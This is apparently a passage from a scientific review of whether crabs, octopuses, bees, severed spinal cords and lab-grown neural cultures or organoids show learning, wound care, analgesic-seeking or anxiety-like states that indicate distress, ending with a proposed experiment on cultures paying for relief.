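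To link this ability to consciousness, they first list capacities that they consider jointly sufficient for minimal consciousness, including attention, flexible valuing, memory that extends over time and a distinction between self and world (*The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* gives the full list). They then argue that unlimited associative learning requires all of these capacities working together, so an animal that has it must have completed the evolutionary transition to consciousness. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, call it a "transition marker" for this reason. The argument doesn't show that an animal without this kind of learning lacks consciousness, because they propose these capacities as sufficient for consciousness, not necessary. It also assumes that nothing can learn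 in this open-ended way without the whole set. That may be true of evolved animals but false of a machine whose engineers found another method.

The negative controls described earlier help rank these abilities. The table splits learning by consequences into two forms because they differ greatly in their value as evidence.

| Kind of learning | Found in subjects presumed to feel nothing | Weight as evidence of feeling |
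|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Single-celled organisms | None |
| Sensitisation | Jellyfish, sea anemones | None |
| Simple association | Sleeping people | Very low |
| Consequences, by adjusting an innate response | Severed spinal cords | Low |
| Across a time gap | Decerebrate guinea pigs | Moderate |
| Reversal | Decerebrate cats | Moderate |
| Consequences, with an arbitrary new action | No clear case | Moderate to high |
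| Unlimited associative learning | No clear case | Highest |

The middle of the ranking is uncertain because, if decerebrate animals do feel something, learning across a time gap and reversal learning deserve more weight than they get here.

### Crabs that change shelter

Shore crabs hide from predators in dark crevices, and in a brightly lit tank they quickly enter any dark shelter. *A History of Pain Studies* describes a 2013 experiment in which Barry Magee and Robert Elwood gave each crab a choice of two shelters, one at either end of the tank, in ten two-minute trials. Some crabs received shocks only in the shelter they chose first, and the rest only in the other one. The 10-volt shocks began five seconds after a crab entered and repeated every five seconds while it stayed.

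In the second trial, most crabs went back to the same shelter whether or not they had received shocks there. From the third trial, the crabs that had received shocks were more likely to switch shelters. They also became more likely to leave the shock shelter after entering it. Elwood reports that between 50% and 60% came out in the first five trials and over 80% in the last five, and that no crab came out without a shock.

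The crabs had to overcome a preference to do this, and they learned within two or three trials. *A History of Pain Studies* treats speed as important because pain should draw attention to whatever came just before it, so learning that took many trials would be a reason to doubt that pain was involved. However, crabs choose shelters anyway, so they didn't learn a new action. They may also have only associated a place with shocks.

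In a later study, *No discrimination shock avoidance with sequential presentation of stimuli*, Magee and Elwood (2016) put a partition between the shelters and placed crabs on alternate sides, so that each crab met only one shelter at a time. The crabs never learned which shelter was dangerous, even when they were later offered both together. But as the trials went on, they left the shock shelter more often and sooner, and so received fewer shocks. If the researchers had measured only the choice of shelter, they might have concluded that the shocks didn't bother the crabs.

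### A leg without a brain

Rats can learn from shocks with a part of the nervous system that has no connection to the brain. The psychologist James Grau and his colleagues cut a rat's spinal cord in the upper chest and trained it the next day. The rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging free and a wire taped to one paw (*Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*). When the leg hangs down, the wire touches salt water and completes a circuit. A computer then shocks a muscle in the shin, the leg bends, the wire leaves the water and the shock stops. Over a session of about 30 minutes, the rat holds its leg up for longer and longer, which reduces the number of shocks (*Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury*).

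Every shock makes the leg bend, so repeated stimulation of the muscle or the reflex might be enough to lengthen the bends. To rule this out, the experimenters give each trained rat, called the master, a yoked partner that receives the same shocks at the same times, whatever its own leg is doing. The partner's leg jerks at each shock, but the partner doesn't learn to hold it up. Because the shocks are identical, only the relation between leg position and shock can explain the difference.

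The effects persist when the experimenters later let every rat control its own shocks. Former masters learn faster than rats that have never been shocked, while the yoked rats fail to learn at all. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* reports that this failure lasts for more than 24 hours. In intact animals, psychologists call a similar failure after uncontrollable shocks "learned helplessness" and have used it as a model of depression. A rat's lower spinal cord can produce something very similar by itself, so the same failure in a crab would not be enough to show despair, though a researcher might well interpret it that way.

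Mason and Lavery add that a rat trained on one leg learns faster with the other, and that a cat with a severed spinal cord quickly learns to lift a hind leg higher over an obstacle. These results fit their distinction between adjusting an innate response and acquiring a new one. The rat's cord already bends the leg by reflex when the shock comes, and training only prolongs the bend. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* reports that the start of the shock drives the change, not its end, so relief does not seem to be what teaches the rat to keep its leg up.

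Almost all scientists assume that a severed spinal cord feels nothing. If they are right, learning from a harmful stimulus can happen without feeling, even when the effects last and the experiment includes yoked controls. The cord might instead feel the shocks and have no way to report them. A patient with a severed cord who says that a pinched toe doesn't hurt would then be reporting only what the brain feels, and the brain receives no signal from the toe. Nobody can disprove this, but anyone who accepts it should also take the possibility of distress in neural cultures much more seriously, because a short length of spinal cord would be enough for distress.

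*Metaplasticity and behavior* describes experiments in which animals received food for strengthening a spinal reflex. The brain detected the relation between the reflex and the food, and its signals gradually altered the spinal cord. After long training, the altered reflex survived when the experimenters cut the cord. A lasting change in nerve tissue therefore does not prove that the same tissue learned the relation between an action and its result.

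### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) made the most famous claim of learning in a culture, in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. They grew cortical neurons, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on electrode arrays and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes delivered information about the ball's position. The choice of electrode indicated its height, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 per second, provided further information. Activity in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

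When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes pulsed together 100 times per second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses per second for four seconds, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. A miss therefore interrupted the game for forty times as long as a hit.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining fifteen. The three main controls were dishes containing only the liquid medium, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any information about the ball, and a simulated player driven by random noise. Only the cultures that received the information and feedback increased their average rally length, the number of hits before a miss. Non-neural cells on the same equipment didn't improve either.

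The *t* statistics for the change were 6.15 for mouse cells over 101 sessions and 10.44 for human cells over 138. If the test paired early and late scores from the same session, dividing by the square root of the number of sessions gives an improvement of about 0.6 standard deviations for the mouse cells and 0.9 for the human cells. Those are substantial effects, but the human cells improved partly because they started badly. In the first five minutes they did worse than dishes with no cells. By the end their average rallies were longer than those of every control, but they did not have significantly more rallies of over three hits than the empty dishes. The sessions also came from only nine mouse and eleven human cultures, and P values as small as the published ones are possible only if the analysis treated repeated sessions with the same culture as independent. The learning is probably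 real, but less certain than those P values suggest.

A second experiment compared three kinds of feedback. Some cultures received the usual signals. Others received silence in place of the signals, but the ball still restarted after a miss. For a third group, the ball bounced after a miss and play continued. Only the cultures that received the usual signals improved significantly within sessions, though those that received silence still ended up doing better than those whose misses had no consequence. No group improved significantly from day to day over three days, so there was little sign of lasting memory.

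### Predictability and surprise

Kagan and colleagues chose unpredictable stimulation because of a theory, the free energy principle, whose main developer, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is one of the co-authors. It treats any self-organising system as if it had a model of the causes of its input. In simplified form:

free energy = −ln(probability of the input under the model) + mismatch

Free energy is the sum of surprise and mismatch. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an input, so an input with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30. Mismatch measures how far the system's guesses about the causes of the input are from the best guesses its model allows. It is never below zero, so free energy is at least as large as surprise. A system can lower its free energy by improving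 its guesses or by acting to make its input more predictable. If a culture does this, it should learn to hit the ball, because hitting the ball keeps its input predictable.

In the free energy principle, "surprise" is a quantity of information that can also be calculated for a weather model. The equation does not imply that high free energy feels bad. The theory would explain why cell cultures avoid unpredictable stimulation, but it would not show whether they dislike it.

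The experiment supports the theory only in part. Kagan and colleagues measured the entropy, or disorder, of the cells' activity as a stand-in for surprise. As they had predicted, it was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random stimulation. But when they adjusted for the number of spikes, it rose even higher after silence. If cultures learn to avoid whatever produces this disorder, they should have learned at least as well with silence as with random stimulation, but they learned less. Kagan and colleagues reasonably caution that disorder in the cells' activity need not match disorder in their input, but this also makes the measurement weaker support for the theory.

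### The protest over "sentience"

Most readers took "sentience" in the paper's title to mean feeling, not adaptive responsiveness. Thirty neuroscientists signed a letter of protest in the same journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). According to the Argentine magazine Noticias, their main objection was that the data did not justify calling the neurons' behaviour intelligent and sentient. They also accused the Pong team of overselling its results and leaving out earlier work, and worried that misunderstandings would fuel the ethical debate.

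Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" to be "deflationary". They had defined it as a technical term that doesn't involve experience, like "surprise" and "belief" in the literature on the free energy principle. They conceded that their introduction had omitted some of the earlier studies, which they attributed to a lack of space, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

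The reply rebuts the charge of dishonesty, since the definition was published. But if "sentience" means only adaptive responsiveness, then the Pong experiment was never presented as evidence that the cells feel anything, which is the claim that would matter for welfare. When the paper came out, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones praised the work in a comment for the Science Media Centre and described what the dishes did as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

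### Balancing a pole

In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues gave organoids a harder task: balancing a pole on a simulated cart. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, they grew cortical organoids from mouse stem cells and connected them to the simulation. Such an organoid is smaller than a peppercorn but can contain several million neurons (UC Santa Cruz (2026)). The rate of pulses sent to two neurons indicated the pole's angle, and the firing of two others pushed the cart left or right. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees.

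The organoid received a training signal only after an attempt to balance the pole had ended, and only if its average over the last five attempts had fallen below its average over the last twenty. In one condition, the experimenters stimulated five neurons chosen at random. In another, a reinforcement-learning program chose two neurons to stimulate, favouring pairs whose stimulation had preceded improvement. In a third, the organoid received no training signal.

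Robbins and colleagues counted a 15-minute cycle as proficient if the organoid beat a threshold that their best random controller reached 1% of the time. When the program chose the stimulation, 22.8% of cycles were proficient, compared with 4.4% with random stimulation and 2.3% with none. The rate rose above 45% when they used the program continuously instead of alternating it with the other conditions, according to the University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods*. Drugs that block the receptors for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, stopped the learning, so it required changes in the organoid's connections (AZoLifeSciences, *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark*, 2026).

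Robbins compares the program to a coach who tells the organoid to "tweak it a little bit". The result has little to do with aversion, because the program tracked which signals led to better balancing, and the organoid's connections changed in response to the signals the program selected. This resembles what happened in the rats whose brains detected the relation between reflex and food while their spinal cords stored the result. Nothing suggests that the organoid was trying to avoid the training signal, and the training did not depend on avoidance.

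Noticias reports that the organoids had forgotten almost everything after 45 minutes of rest. A severed spinal cord retains learning better. Lena Smirnova of Johns Hopkins University, who was not involved in the research, told Science News that short-term memory is a good step towards the long-term memory that organoids would still need to show.

### The search for food by odour

The grid-world study by Zhou and colleagues is the largest attempt so far to find out when cultures learn. The researchers tested 1,296 combinations of pulse settings, including rate, current and width, on 26 cultures over more than 4,000 hours. They then selected 64 combinations and retested each four times. Twelve produced consistent improvement.

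The retests on different cultures make luck a poor explanation, even though so many combinations were tried that a few would do well by chance. The twelve successful combinations also share three of the six settings, including the current, and differ only in the highest pulse rate, the pulse width and the speed of the game. In the experiment with five short episodes separated by rests, performance began to rise in the third episode. Cultures with the best settings earned 5.6 times as much reward as a recording of spontaneous activity played through the same software.

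The decoder never changed during a trial, so it could not have done the learning. Zhou and colleagues also measured whether the agent's actions agreed better with the odour from episode to episode. Agreement rose for the best 1% of settings, fell for the worst 1%, and stayed flat when they shuffled the link between regions and actions or used dishes without neurons. Choosing settings by their scores will favour runs in which agreement happened to rise, so the reappearance of learning in new cultures is more informative than the size of the increase.

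Every combination used the same feedback procedure, with irregular pulses after bad moves. Cultures rarely learned to avoid these pulses, which is slight evidence against a strong aversion. If the pulses were strongly unpleasant, one might expect cultures to learn to avoid them under many settings, as crabs learned to avoid shocks within three trials. The evidence is only slight because a culture may be unable to connect the pulses with its own activity, just as the crabs could not tell the shelters apart when they met them one at a time.

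### The circle in calling a signal aversive

People who infer distress in a cell culture from its learning usually argue that irregular pulses are aversive because the cells change their activity in a way that makes the pulses rarer. Aversive stimuli feel bad, they reason, so the pulses feel bad to the cells.

The word "aversive" changes meaning halfway through the argument. When someone infers from the change in activity that a signal is aversive, the word means only that the signal tends to become rarer, but in the next sentence it means unpleasant. If we call a signal aversive because it is avoided, the same avoidance can't also prove that it feels bad.

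A culture could come to avoid stimulation without disliking it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the culture's connections can be in one of two arrangements. The paddle hits the ball 80% of the time in arrangement A and 20% of the time in arrangement B. A hit leaves the arrangement unchanged. After a miss, random stimulation disturbs the connections and has a 50% chance of switching them to the other arrangement.

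- In A, the chance of switching after any one ball is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- In B, it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
- In the long run, the culture spends 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 80% of its time in A.

A culture that began in either arrangement with equal probability would hit half the balls at first and eventually 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). It would improve only because the stimulation breaks up bad arrangements more often than good ones, but to an observer it would appear to have learned to avoid random stimulation. Similarly, someone who shakes a tray whenever a marble is outside a hollow will usually end up with the marble in the hollow, even though the marble doesn't dislike being shaken.

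Real cultures have far more than two arrangements, and nobody has shown that they learn in exactly this way. But this account is close to what Zhou and colleagues mean by calling their irregular pulses "plasticity inducing", and it fits other evidence. Strong (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a lifeless gel to a simulated Pong game through an electrode array, and its performance improved as the gel acquired a kind of physical memory. Robbins and colleagues cite the gel as a reason to interpret apparent learning carefully. Almost everyone will accept the gel as a negative control, which makes it more useful here than a decerebrate rat.

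Nerve tissue can also change without a good or bad outcome to learn from. *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) describes a University of Tokyo experiment in which researchers joined three human organoids and stimulated two of them 100 times each day for two weeks. At first, a computer could not identify from the third organoid's activity which of the two had received the pulse. By the end, its accuracy was well above chance. There was no reward, punishment or task, so repetition alone had reorganised the network.

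### Evidence from outside the circle

Psychologists faced the same circular reasoning with rewards, which they defined as whatever strengthens behaviour and then used to explain why behaviour grows stronger. To avoid this, Paul Meehl suggested in 1950 that a stimulus that is a reward in one situation should also work as a reward in others, so one experiment can identify it and a different one can test the explanation. A harmful stimulus that matters to an animal should likewise affect behaviour that the experimenters never trained.

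Crabs pass this kind of test. In Elwood's experiments, some hermit crabs received weak shocks and stayed in their shells. When later offered a new shell, they approached it sooner, inspected it less and were more likely to move in than crabs that had not been shocked. Similar changes appeared even when the offer came a day later. The shocks seem to have lowered the value of the old shell, since the crabs had not been rewarded for changing shells and had no shock to escape when the new one was offered.

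Experimenters could give a culture a comparable test. They would first train it at Pong with irregular pulses after each miss. They would then connect it to a different task, with other regions controlling the actions, and check whether it also learned from the same pulses there. Success would be better evidence than another good score at Pong, but the mechanism in the example with two arrangements could still explain it, because disturbing the connections should help break up bad arrangements in any task.

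To rule out disturbance of the connections as the explanation, researchers would need a second signal that disturbs them just as much. If the cells learned to avoid only one of the signals, disturbance alone could not explain the difference. Each trained culture should also have a yoked partner that receives the same pulses regardless of its own activity. Neither the Pong study nor the odour study lists a yoked culture among its controls. A difference between the trained and yoked cultures would show that the trained culture is sensitive to the consequences of its activity, though the spinal rats passed that test too.

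A more informative test would change the value of an outcome after training. Rats trained to press a lever for sugar press it less if the sugar has since made them ill somewhere else, even before they taste it again at the lever, so they must have learned which outcome the lever produces as well as the habit of pressing. Researchers could similarly train a culture to associate one action with a certain pulse pattern, then pair that pattern with irregular stimulation while the game is off. If the culture avoided the action at the first opportunity afterwards, disturbed connections would be a much less likely explanation, since the action had never led to the irregular pulses.

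Even this would show only that the culture represents outcomes as better or worse, which a program can do without feeling. It would be evidence of valence mainly if the culture also showed signs that don't depend on learning, such as a general change in its state that outlasts the signal and affects unrelated activity. It is doubtful that existing cultures have such states. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, an earlier study of training cultures, describes their lack of attention and behavioural drives as an advantage, because it makes them simpler to study than animals. An animal without drives would have little reason to mind a shock. Until someone finds such states in a culture, a better score at Pong or in the grid world should barely change the estimated probability of distress.

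## Injury care, painkillers and anxiety-like states

A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away at once and may then nurse it for an hour. The nursing is better evidence of distress than the flinch, so biologists look for animals that tend a wound, seek relief or stay wary after the harmful event is over. A lasting reaction can still be misleading, because the stimulus may have lasted too. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an ongoing injury from a state that persists after its cause has gone.

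### Tending a wound

Some of the best evidence comes from octopuses. *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* (Schnell, Browning and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which algae octopuses with a crushed arm held the wound in their beaks for at least ten minutes. Six hours later they had stopped grooming it and kept the injured part close to the body, and three of the five wrapped other arms around it. Uninjured octopuses did none of this. A single reflex would not easily explain the change from grooming the wound to guarding it.

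Squid don't tend their wounds, even when they can reach them. After an injury, their sensory neurons become more sensitive on both sides of the body, so a squid may have no signal showing where the wound is. Injured squid also become more alert to threats in general. The lack of wound care is therefore weak evidence that the injury doesn't feel bad.

The evidence from prawns is more disputed. In 2008 Barr and colleagues brushed one antenna of each glass prawn with water or benzocaine, a local anaesthetic. Five minutes later they treated the same antenna with acetic acid, caustic soda or water, or pinched it. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* reports that after acid or caustic soda, prawns groomed the antenna by pulling it through their small front claws, and rubbed it against the tank. Benzocaine reduced both behaviours. Pinched prawns rubbed the antenna but didn't groom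 it, and benzocaine made no significant difference to the rubbing.

Puri and Faulkes (2010), in *Do Decapod Crustaceans Have Nociceptors for Extreme pH?*, tried to reproduce the glass prawn result in red swamp crayfish, white shrimp and grass shrimp. None of the animals groomed the treated antenna, even though the crayfish and white shrimp received much more concentrated chemicals than the prawns had. Caustic soda made grass shrimp less active in one experiment, but not in two repeats. Puri and Faulkes also recorded from the antennal nerves of crayfish and found no neurons that responded reliably to acid or caustic soda, though the nerves still responded to touch. They suggest that the glass prawns were simply grooming, not reacting to damage. In the original experiment, benzocaine alone had increased grooming, which is unexpected for an anaesthetic. They stress that they are not claiming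 that crustaceans lack nociceptors or feel no pain.

Puri and Faulkes didn't test glass prawns, so their negative result limits how far the original finding generalises but doesn't refute it. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming*, tested glass prawns again, applying caustic soda to one eyestalk. The prawns nipped and picked at that eyestalk more than the other. Benzocaine reduced this behaviour, but benzocaine alone also made the prawns pick at the treated eyestalk. The directed grooming therefore looks real, but the anaesthetic's effect is hard to interpret.

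An injection leaves little on the surface to clean off, so it is a better test of whether rubbing is more than cleaning. In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs*, Barr and Elwood report that crabs with acid injected into one leg rubbed the leg and held it off the floor, and some shed it. Heat leaves nothing to clean off either. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* reports that bees groomed an antenna more in the two minutes after it touched a 65 °C probe. *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, published in May 2026, found the same behavior in crickets, using observers who did not know which treatment each cricket had received. According to ScienceAlert, the crickets' grooming tapered off over several minutes, and the researchers compare it to rubbing a burned hand as the sting fades.

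The best explanation that doesn't involve feeling is that the damaged tissue keeps sending signals, and a circuit with a map of the body directs grooming to their source. In *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, Crook (2021) describes pygmy octopuses that groomed an acid-injected arm with their beaks throughout a 20-minute trial. In tissue from dead octopuses, with the brain removed, the nerves leading from an injected arm kept firing for more than 30 minutes. The observed grooming didn't outlast the firing, so it doesn't require a lasting state in the brain. The crickets' grooming could also have tapered off because signals from the antenna faded. Guarding that begins hours later and takes a new form is harder to explain this way.

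### When a drug dampens the response

If a painkiller reduces a reaction to harm, pain may have caused the reaction. Live Science's *New study confirms lobsters feel pain* describes an April 2026 experiment in which researchers gave Norway lobsters a ten-second electric shock. Shocked lobsters tried to escape by flipping their tails, but only seven of 13 did so after lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and three of 13 after aspirin. The researchers argue that the drugs would not have worked if the current had simply made the muscles contract.

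That is a good argument against direct muscle stimulation, but it doesn't distinguish pain from a nociceptive reflex. Lidocaine blocks nerve signals, which a reflex needs whether or not the animal feels anything. Even the mimosa plant described earlier reacts less to a flame after lidocaine.

Drugs can also restore normal behaviour for reasons unrelated to feeling. *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* reports that lame birds took about 34 seconds to complete an obstacle course, but 18 seconds after being given carprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug. Healthy birds took about 11 seconds with or without it. The lame birds may have hurt less, but *Thermal Nociceptive Threshold Testing Detects Altered Sensory Processing in Broiler Chickens* notes that reduced inflammation could produce such results without any pain relief.

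Rodents learn to avoid a chamber where they received an irritant injection. In experiments reviewed in *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain*, the drugs timolol and clonidine prevented this avoidance at doses too low to reduce the immediate reaction to the irritant. The immediate reaction and the later avoidance therefore depend on at least partly different processes, and the avoidance is more relevant to distress.

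### Seeking relief only when hurt

Seeking a painkiller is better evidence of pain when injured animals do it and healthy ones don't, because an animal that works for a painkiller might simply like the drug. In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens* (Danbury, 2000), chickens learned to tell apart feeds of different colours, one of which contained carprofen. Lame birds ate significantly more of the medicated feed than healthy birds, and the lamer they were, the larger its share of their diet. Rats with arthritis also drank solutions containing painkillers, while healthy rats preferred sugar solution.

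The result doesn't extend to every injury in chickens. Freire, Glatz and Hinch (2008) offered the painkiller carprofen to young hens with trimmed beaks and concluded that self-administering it did not alleviate their pain.

Crook's octopus experiment tested relief-seeking with conditioned place preference, in which an animal learns to associate a place with what it experienced there. The tank had two end chambers, one with spotted walls and the other with striped walls. On the first day each octopus explored for 15 minutes, and Crook recorded which chamber it preferred. The next day she injected dilute acetic acid into one arm and confined the octopus to its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. She then injected lidocaine at the same site and confined the octopus to the other chamber. Five to six hours later, without further drugs, the octopus could choose between the chambers again.

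Octopuses given acid and then lidocaine came to prefer the chamber where they had received the lidocaine. Octopuses given harmless saline instead of acid, followed by lidocaine, did not change their preference, so the drug was not attractive in itself. In a separate comparison without lidocaine, octopuses avoided the chamber where they had been confined after the acid, while those given only saline did not. Each group had seven or eight animals.

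Schnell and colleagues point out that no group received acid and then saline, instead of lidocaine, before confinement in the second chamber. An octopus that had learned to avoid the first chamber would spend more time in the second even if lidocaine had given it no relief. The experiment is therefore good evidence that octopuses avoid a place associated with the acid, but weaker evidence that they value relief. For this reason, Schnell and colleagues give only medium confidence for analgesia preference, down from "high" in 2021. They count six criteria for octopuses in their discussion but seven in their abstract. Under the 2021 scheme, meeting six criteria instead of seven would lower the verdict from "very strong" to "strong".

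Lidocaine acted in the octopus's arm, so even if the experiment had included the missing control, a preference for the drug would have shown only that the octopus values an end to the signals from its arm. Schnell and colleagues think a drug that acts in the brain, possibly on areas involved in pain, would be more informative.

Groening, Venini and Srinivasan (2017), in *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, tested whether bees would seek relief by drinking morphine. They put a tight clip on one leg of some bees, cut off the end of a leg on others, and offered sugar solution with and without morphine. The clip made no difference. Over four days, the bees with amputations drank more of the morphine solution than uninjured bees (0.25 grams against 0.20), but they also drank more in total (0.75 grams against 0.65), so morphine solution made up about a third of the total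 in both groups. Groening and colleagues think the injured bees drank more because they needed extra energy for an immune response.

The negative result is weak evidence. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* objects that insects lack opioid receptors, and that bees offered both feeders at once may not connect one of them with an effect that comes later. The first objection is not decisive, because morphine injections reduce honeybees' stinging response to shocks, perhaps through other receptors. The second applies even if the drug works. Timing may also have affected an experiment on calves described by Sinmez and colleagues. Calves whose horn buds had been removed preferred a pen associated with one painkiller but avoided a pen associated with another, possibly because the second drug wore off while they were still there.

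An animal can also seek relief without feeling relief. An unfelt signal could strengthen whatever choice preceded an improvement in the body's condition. Honeybees switch between foods to balance their diet, and a similar process could lead a lame chicken to choose feed that helps it walk better. Brown and Birch list this mechanism as an "unconsciously learned habit". This explanation fits the chickens' behaviour fairly well, but it assumes that the body generates an unfelt signal that teaches the animal as pain would.

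### Wary crayfish and pessimistic bees

Anxiety involves no wound, so it is closer to the kind of distress that tissue without nociceptors could have. Crayfish in a cross-shaped maze with two lit arms and two dark ones explore all four, with a slight preference for the dark. After repeated electric shocks, they spend far less time in the light. They were not shocked in the maze, so this avoidance is not just a learned fear of one location. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* reports that shocked crayfish given chlordiazepoxide, a drug for human anxiety, used the lit arms as much as unshocked ones did.

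Serotonin, a chemical messenger, seems to control the change. Stressed crayfish have more of it in their brains. *Serotonin in Animal Cognition and Behavior* reports that giving crayfish serotonin makes them avoid light, and that drugs that block its receptors reduce the avoidance. This suggests an explanation that doesn't require feeling: serotonin that lingers after the shock could strengthen an existing tendency to avoid light. A drug that weakened this tendency again would then appear to calm the animal.

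A judgement-bias test measures how an animal interprets an ambiguous signal. Anxious people tend to expect the worse outcome, and so do rats and dogs in poor conditions. In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) trained honeybees with two odours mixed in different proportions. A 1:9 mixture signalled sugar, and a 9:1 mixture signalled bitter quinine or, for some bees, weaker sugar. The researchers then shook half the bees for a minute to simulate a predator attacking the hive. Afterwards, they presented all the bees with both mixtures and three in between.

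The 78 shaken bees were less likely than the 69 others to extend their mouthparts to the 9:1 mixture and to the mixture closest to it. They responded normally to the sugar odour, so they had not lost interest in food. In a separate group of bees, shaking lowered dopamine, octopamine and serotonin in the blood. Bateson and colleagues say they cannot make claims about subjective feelings, but argue that it would be inconsistent to accept this bias as proof of anxiety in dogs or rats but not in bees.

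The inconsistency could equally be a reason to trust the test less in dogs. Shaken and unshaken bees differed most in their response to the punished odour, which was not very ambiguous because they had already learned about it. Shaking might have made the bees better at telling the odours apart, perhaps by increasing their attention, rather than making them pessimistic.

*Physically stressed bees expect less reward* (Procenko, Read and Nityananda, 2024) used a test designed to exclude such explanations. Bumblebees had to enter one of two chambers to indicate whether a colour signalled a high or low reward, so a bee could not appear pessimistic just by doing nothing. Stressed bees chose the high-reward chamber less often than unstressed ones when the colour was ambiguous. Two of the researchers also rejected the evidence for trade-offs in bees, so they do not readily accept claims about insect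 emotion. Still, *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* notes that biologists have used judgement-bias tests on only three kinds of invertebrate: honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies.

A change in expectation doesn't have to be felt. Suppose a bee extends its mouthparts whenever

p × b > (1 − p) × c

where *p* is the estimated chance of sugar, *b* is the benefit of sugar and *c* is the cost of quinine. If *b* and *c* are both 1, the bee responds to any odour with a chance of sugar above 50%. If shaking raises *c* to 2, the chance has to exceed 67%, so the bee now refuses an odour with a 60% chance that it would have accepted before. This would be a sensible adjustment in a dangerous environment, and the formula describes it fully without mentioning a feeling.

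### Drugs in a dish and moods in software

These indicators apply differently to the living and digital parts of a hybrid system. A cultured layer of neurons has no body to tend. A robot connected to it could hold a damaged leg off the ground, but a line of software could produce the same behaviour. The guarding would be evidence about the cells only if it depended on their activity and varied with the place of injury in a way that nobody had programmed.

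A drug's effect on tissue in a dish provides almost no evidence of distress. Drugs that act on ion channels or receptors change the firing of nerve tissue whether or not the tissue belongs to something that feels. Schnell and colleagues make this point about fluoxetine, an antidepressant, which increased spontaneous firing in injured tissue from dead octopuses. The experiment could not show that the drug eased anything in a live animal. Similarly, if lidocaine silenced the waves in Pasca's pain-pathway assembloid, the result would only show that the drug blocks nerve signals, which pharmacologists already know.

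Software has no drug receptors, so it cannot literally meet the drug criteria. A programmer could write a command called "painkiller" that halves the output of a damage sensor, but the name would not be evidence of distress. The closest equivalent to relief-seeking would be a system giving something up to change its own internal state, but only when that state is bad by some independent measure.

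Persistence is much easier to imitate. Suppose a robot's controller stores a number *m*, which a collision sets to 1 and which then falls by 10% at every step. In the formula for the bee's choice, replace *c* with 1 + *m*. Before a collision, the robot explores a place with a 60% chance of reward. Afterwards it avoids such a place for six steps and explores it at the seventh, when *m* has fallen below 0.5. The collision therefore leaves a lasting state that makes the robot's unrelated choices more pessimistic. A command that sets *m* to zero would end this state, as chlordiazepoxide did in the crayfish.

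More elaborate software can also imitate chemical messengers that spread through the brain. Sinmez and colleagues describe artificial networks in which diffusing signals help them learn when feedback is delayed, and conclude that such signalling is not a marker of consciousness. If the software stores a hybrid system's mood, that mood is therefore weak evidence about the cells. Researchers would need to find a slow change in the tissue itself and show that this change, rather than a number stored in the software, alters later behaviour.

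### A test of paying for relief

Researchers could test whether a neural culture will give up something it otherwise works to obtain in order to turn off irregular stimulation. A test without this trade-off would not be enough, because rats with severed spinal cords also learn to stop shocks, and random disturbance of the culture's connections could produce the same result.

1. The experimenters fix the decoder in advance. They teach the culture one action that earns regular bursts of pulses and another that stops a minute-long train of irregular pulses. If it can't learn both, the test ends.
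2. They set a price for stopping the train: the loss of zero, one, two or four seconds of regular bursts. They offer the switch at each price during irregular stimulation, during a comparison train that disturbs the cells equally but that the culture has not learned to avoid, and during quiet periods.
3. In some sessions they substitute a dummy switch with the same price and no effect. This serves the purpose of the control missing from the octopus experiment.
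4. They look for a change in the culture's activity that continues after the irregular train has ended, and for a drug that shortens it. In separate sessions, one pulse pattern precedes the drug and another precedes an inactive liquid, so that the culture has a chance to learn about a delayed effect.
5. Once the drugs have washed out, they run the irregular train again and stop it themselves. The culture can then pay for the pattern that preceded the drug or the one that preceded the inactive liquid. They offer the same choice when there has been no train.

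If the culture seeks relief, it should choose relief less often as it has to give up more to get it, and more often as the irregular stimulation gets stronger. It should rarely choose relief during quiet periods and should stop using the dummy switch. At the last step, it should choose the drug's pattern only after an irregular train of stimulation. The stimulation has ended by then, so the culture would be giving something up to change its own state. The experimenters should measure these choices before giving another dose, because the drug could alter the activity that the decoder counts as a choice.

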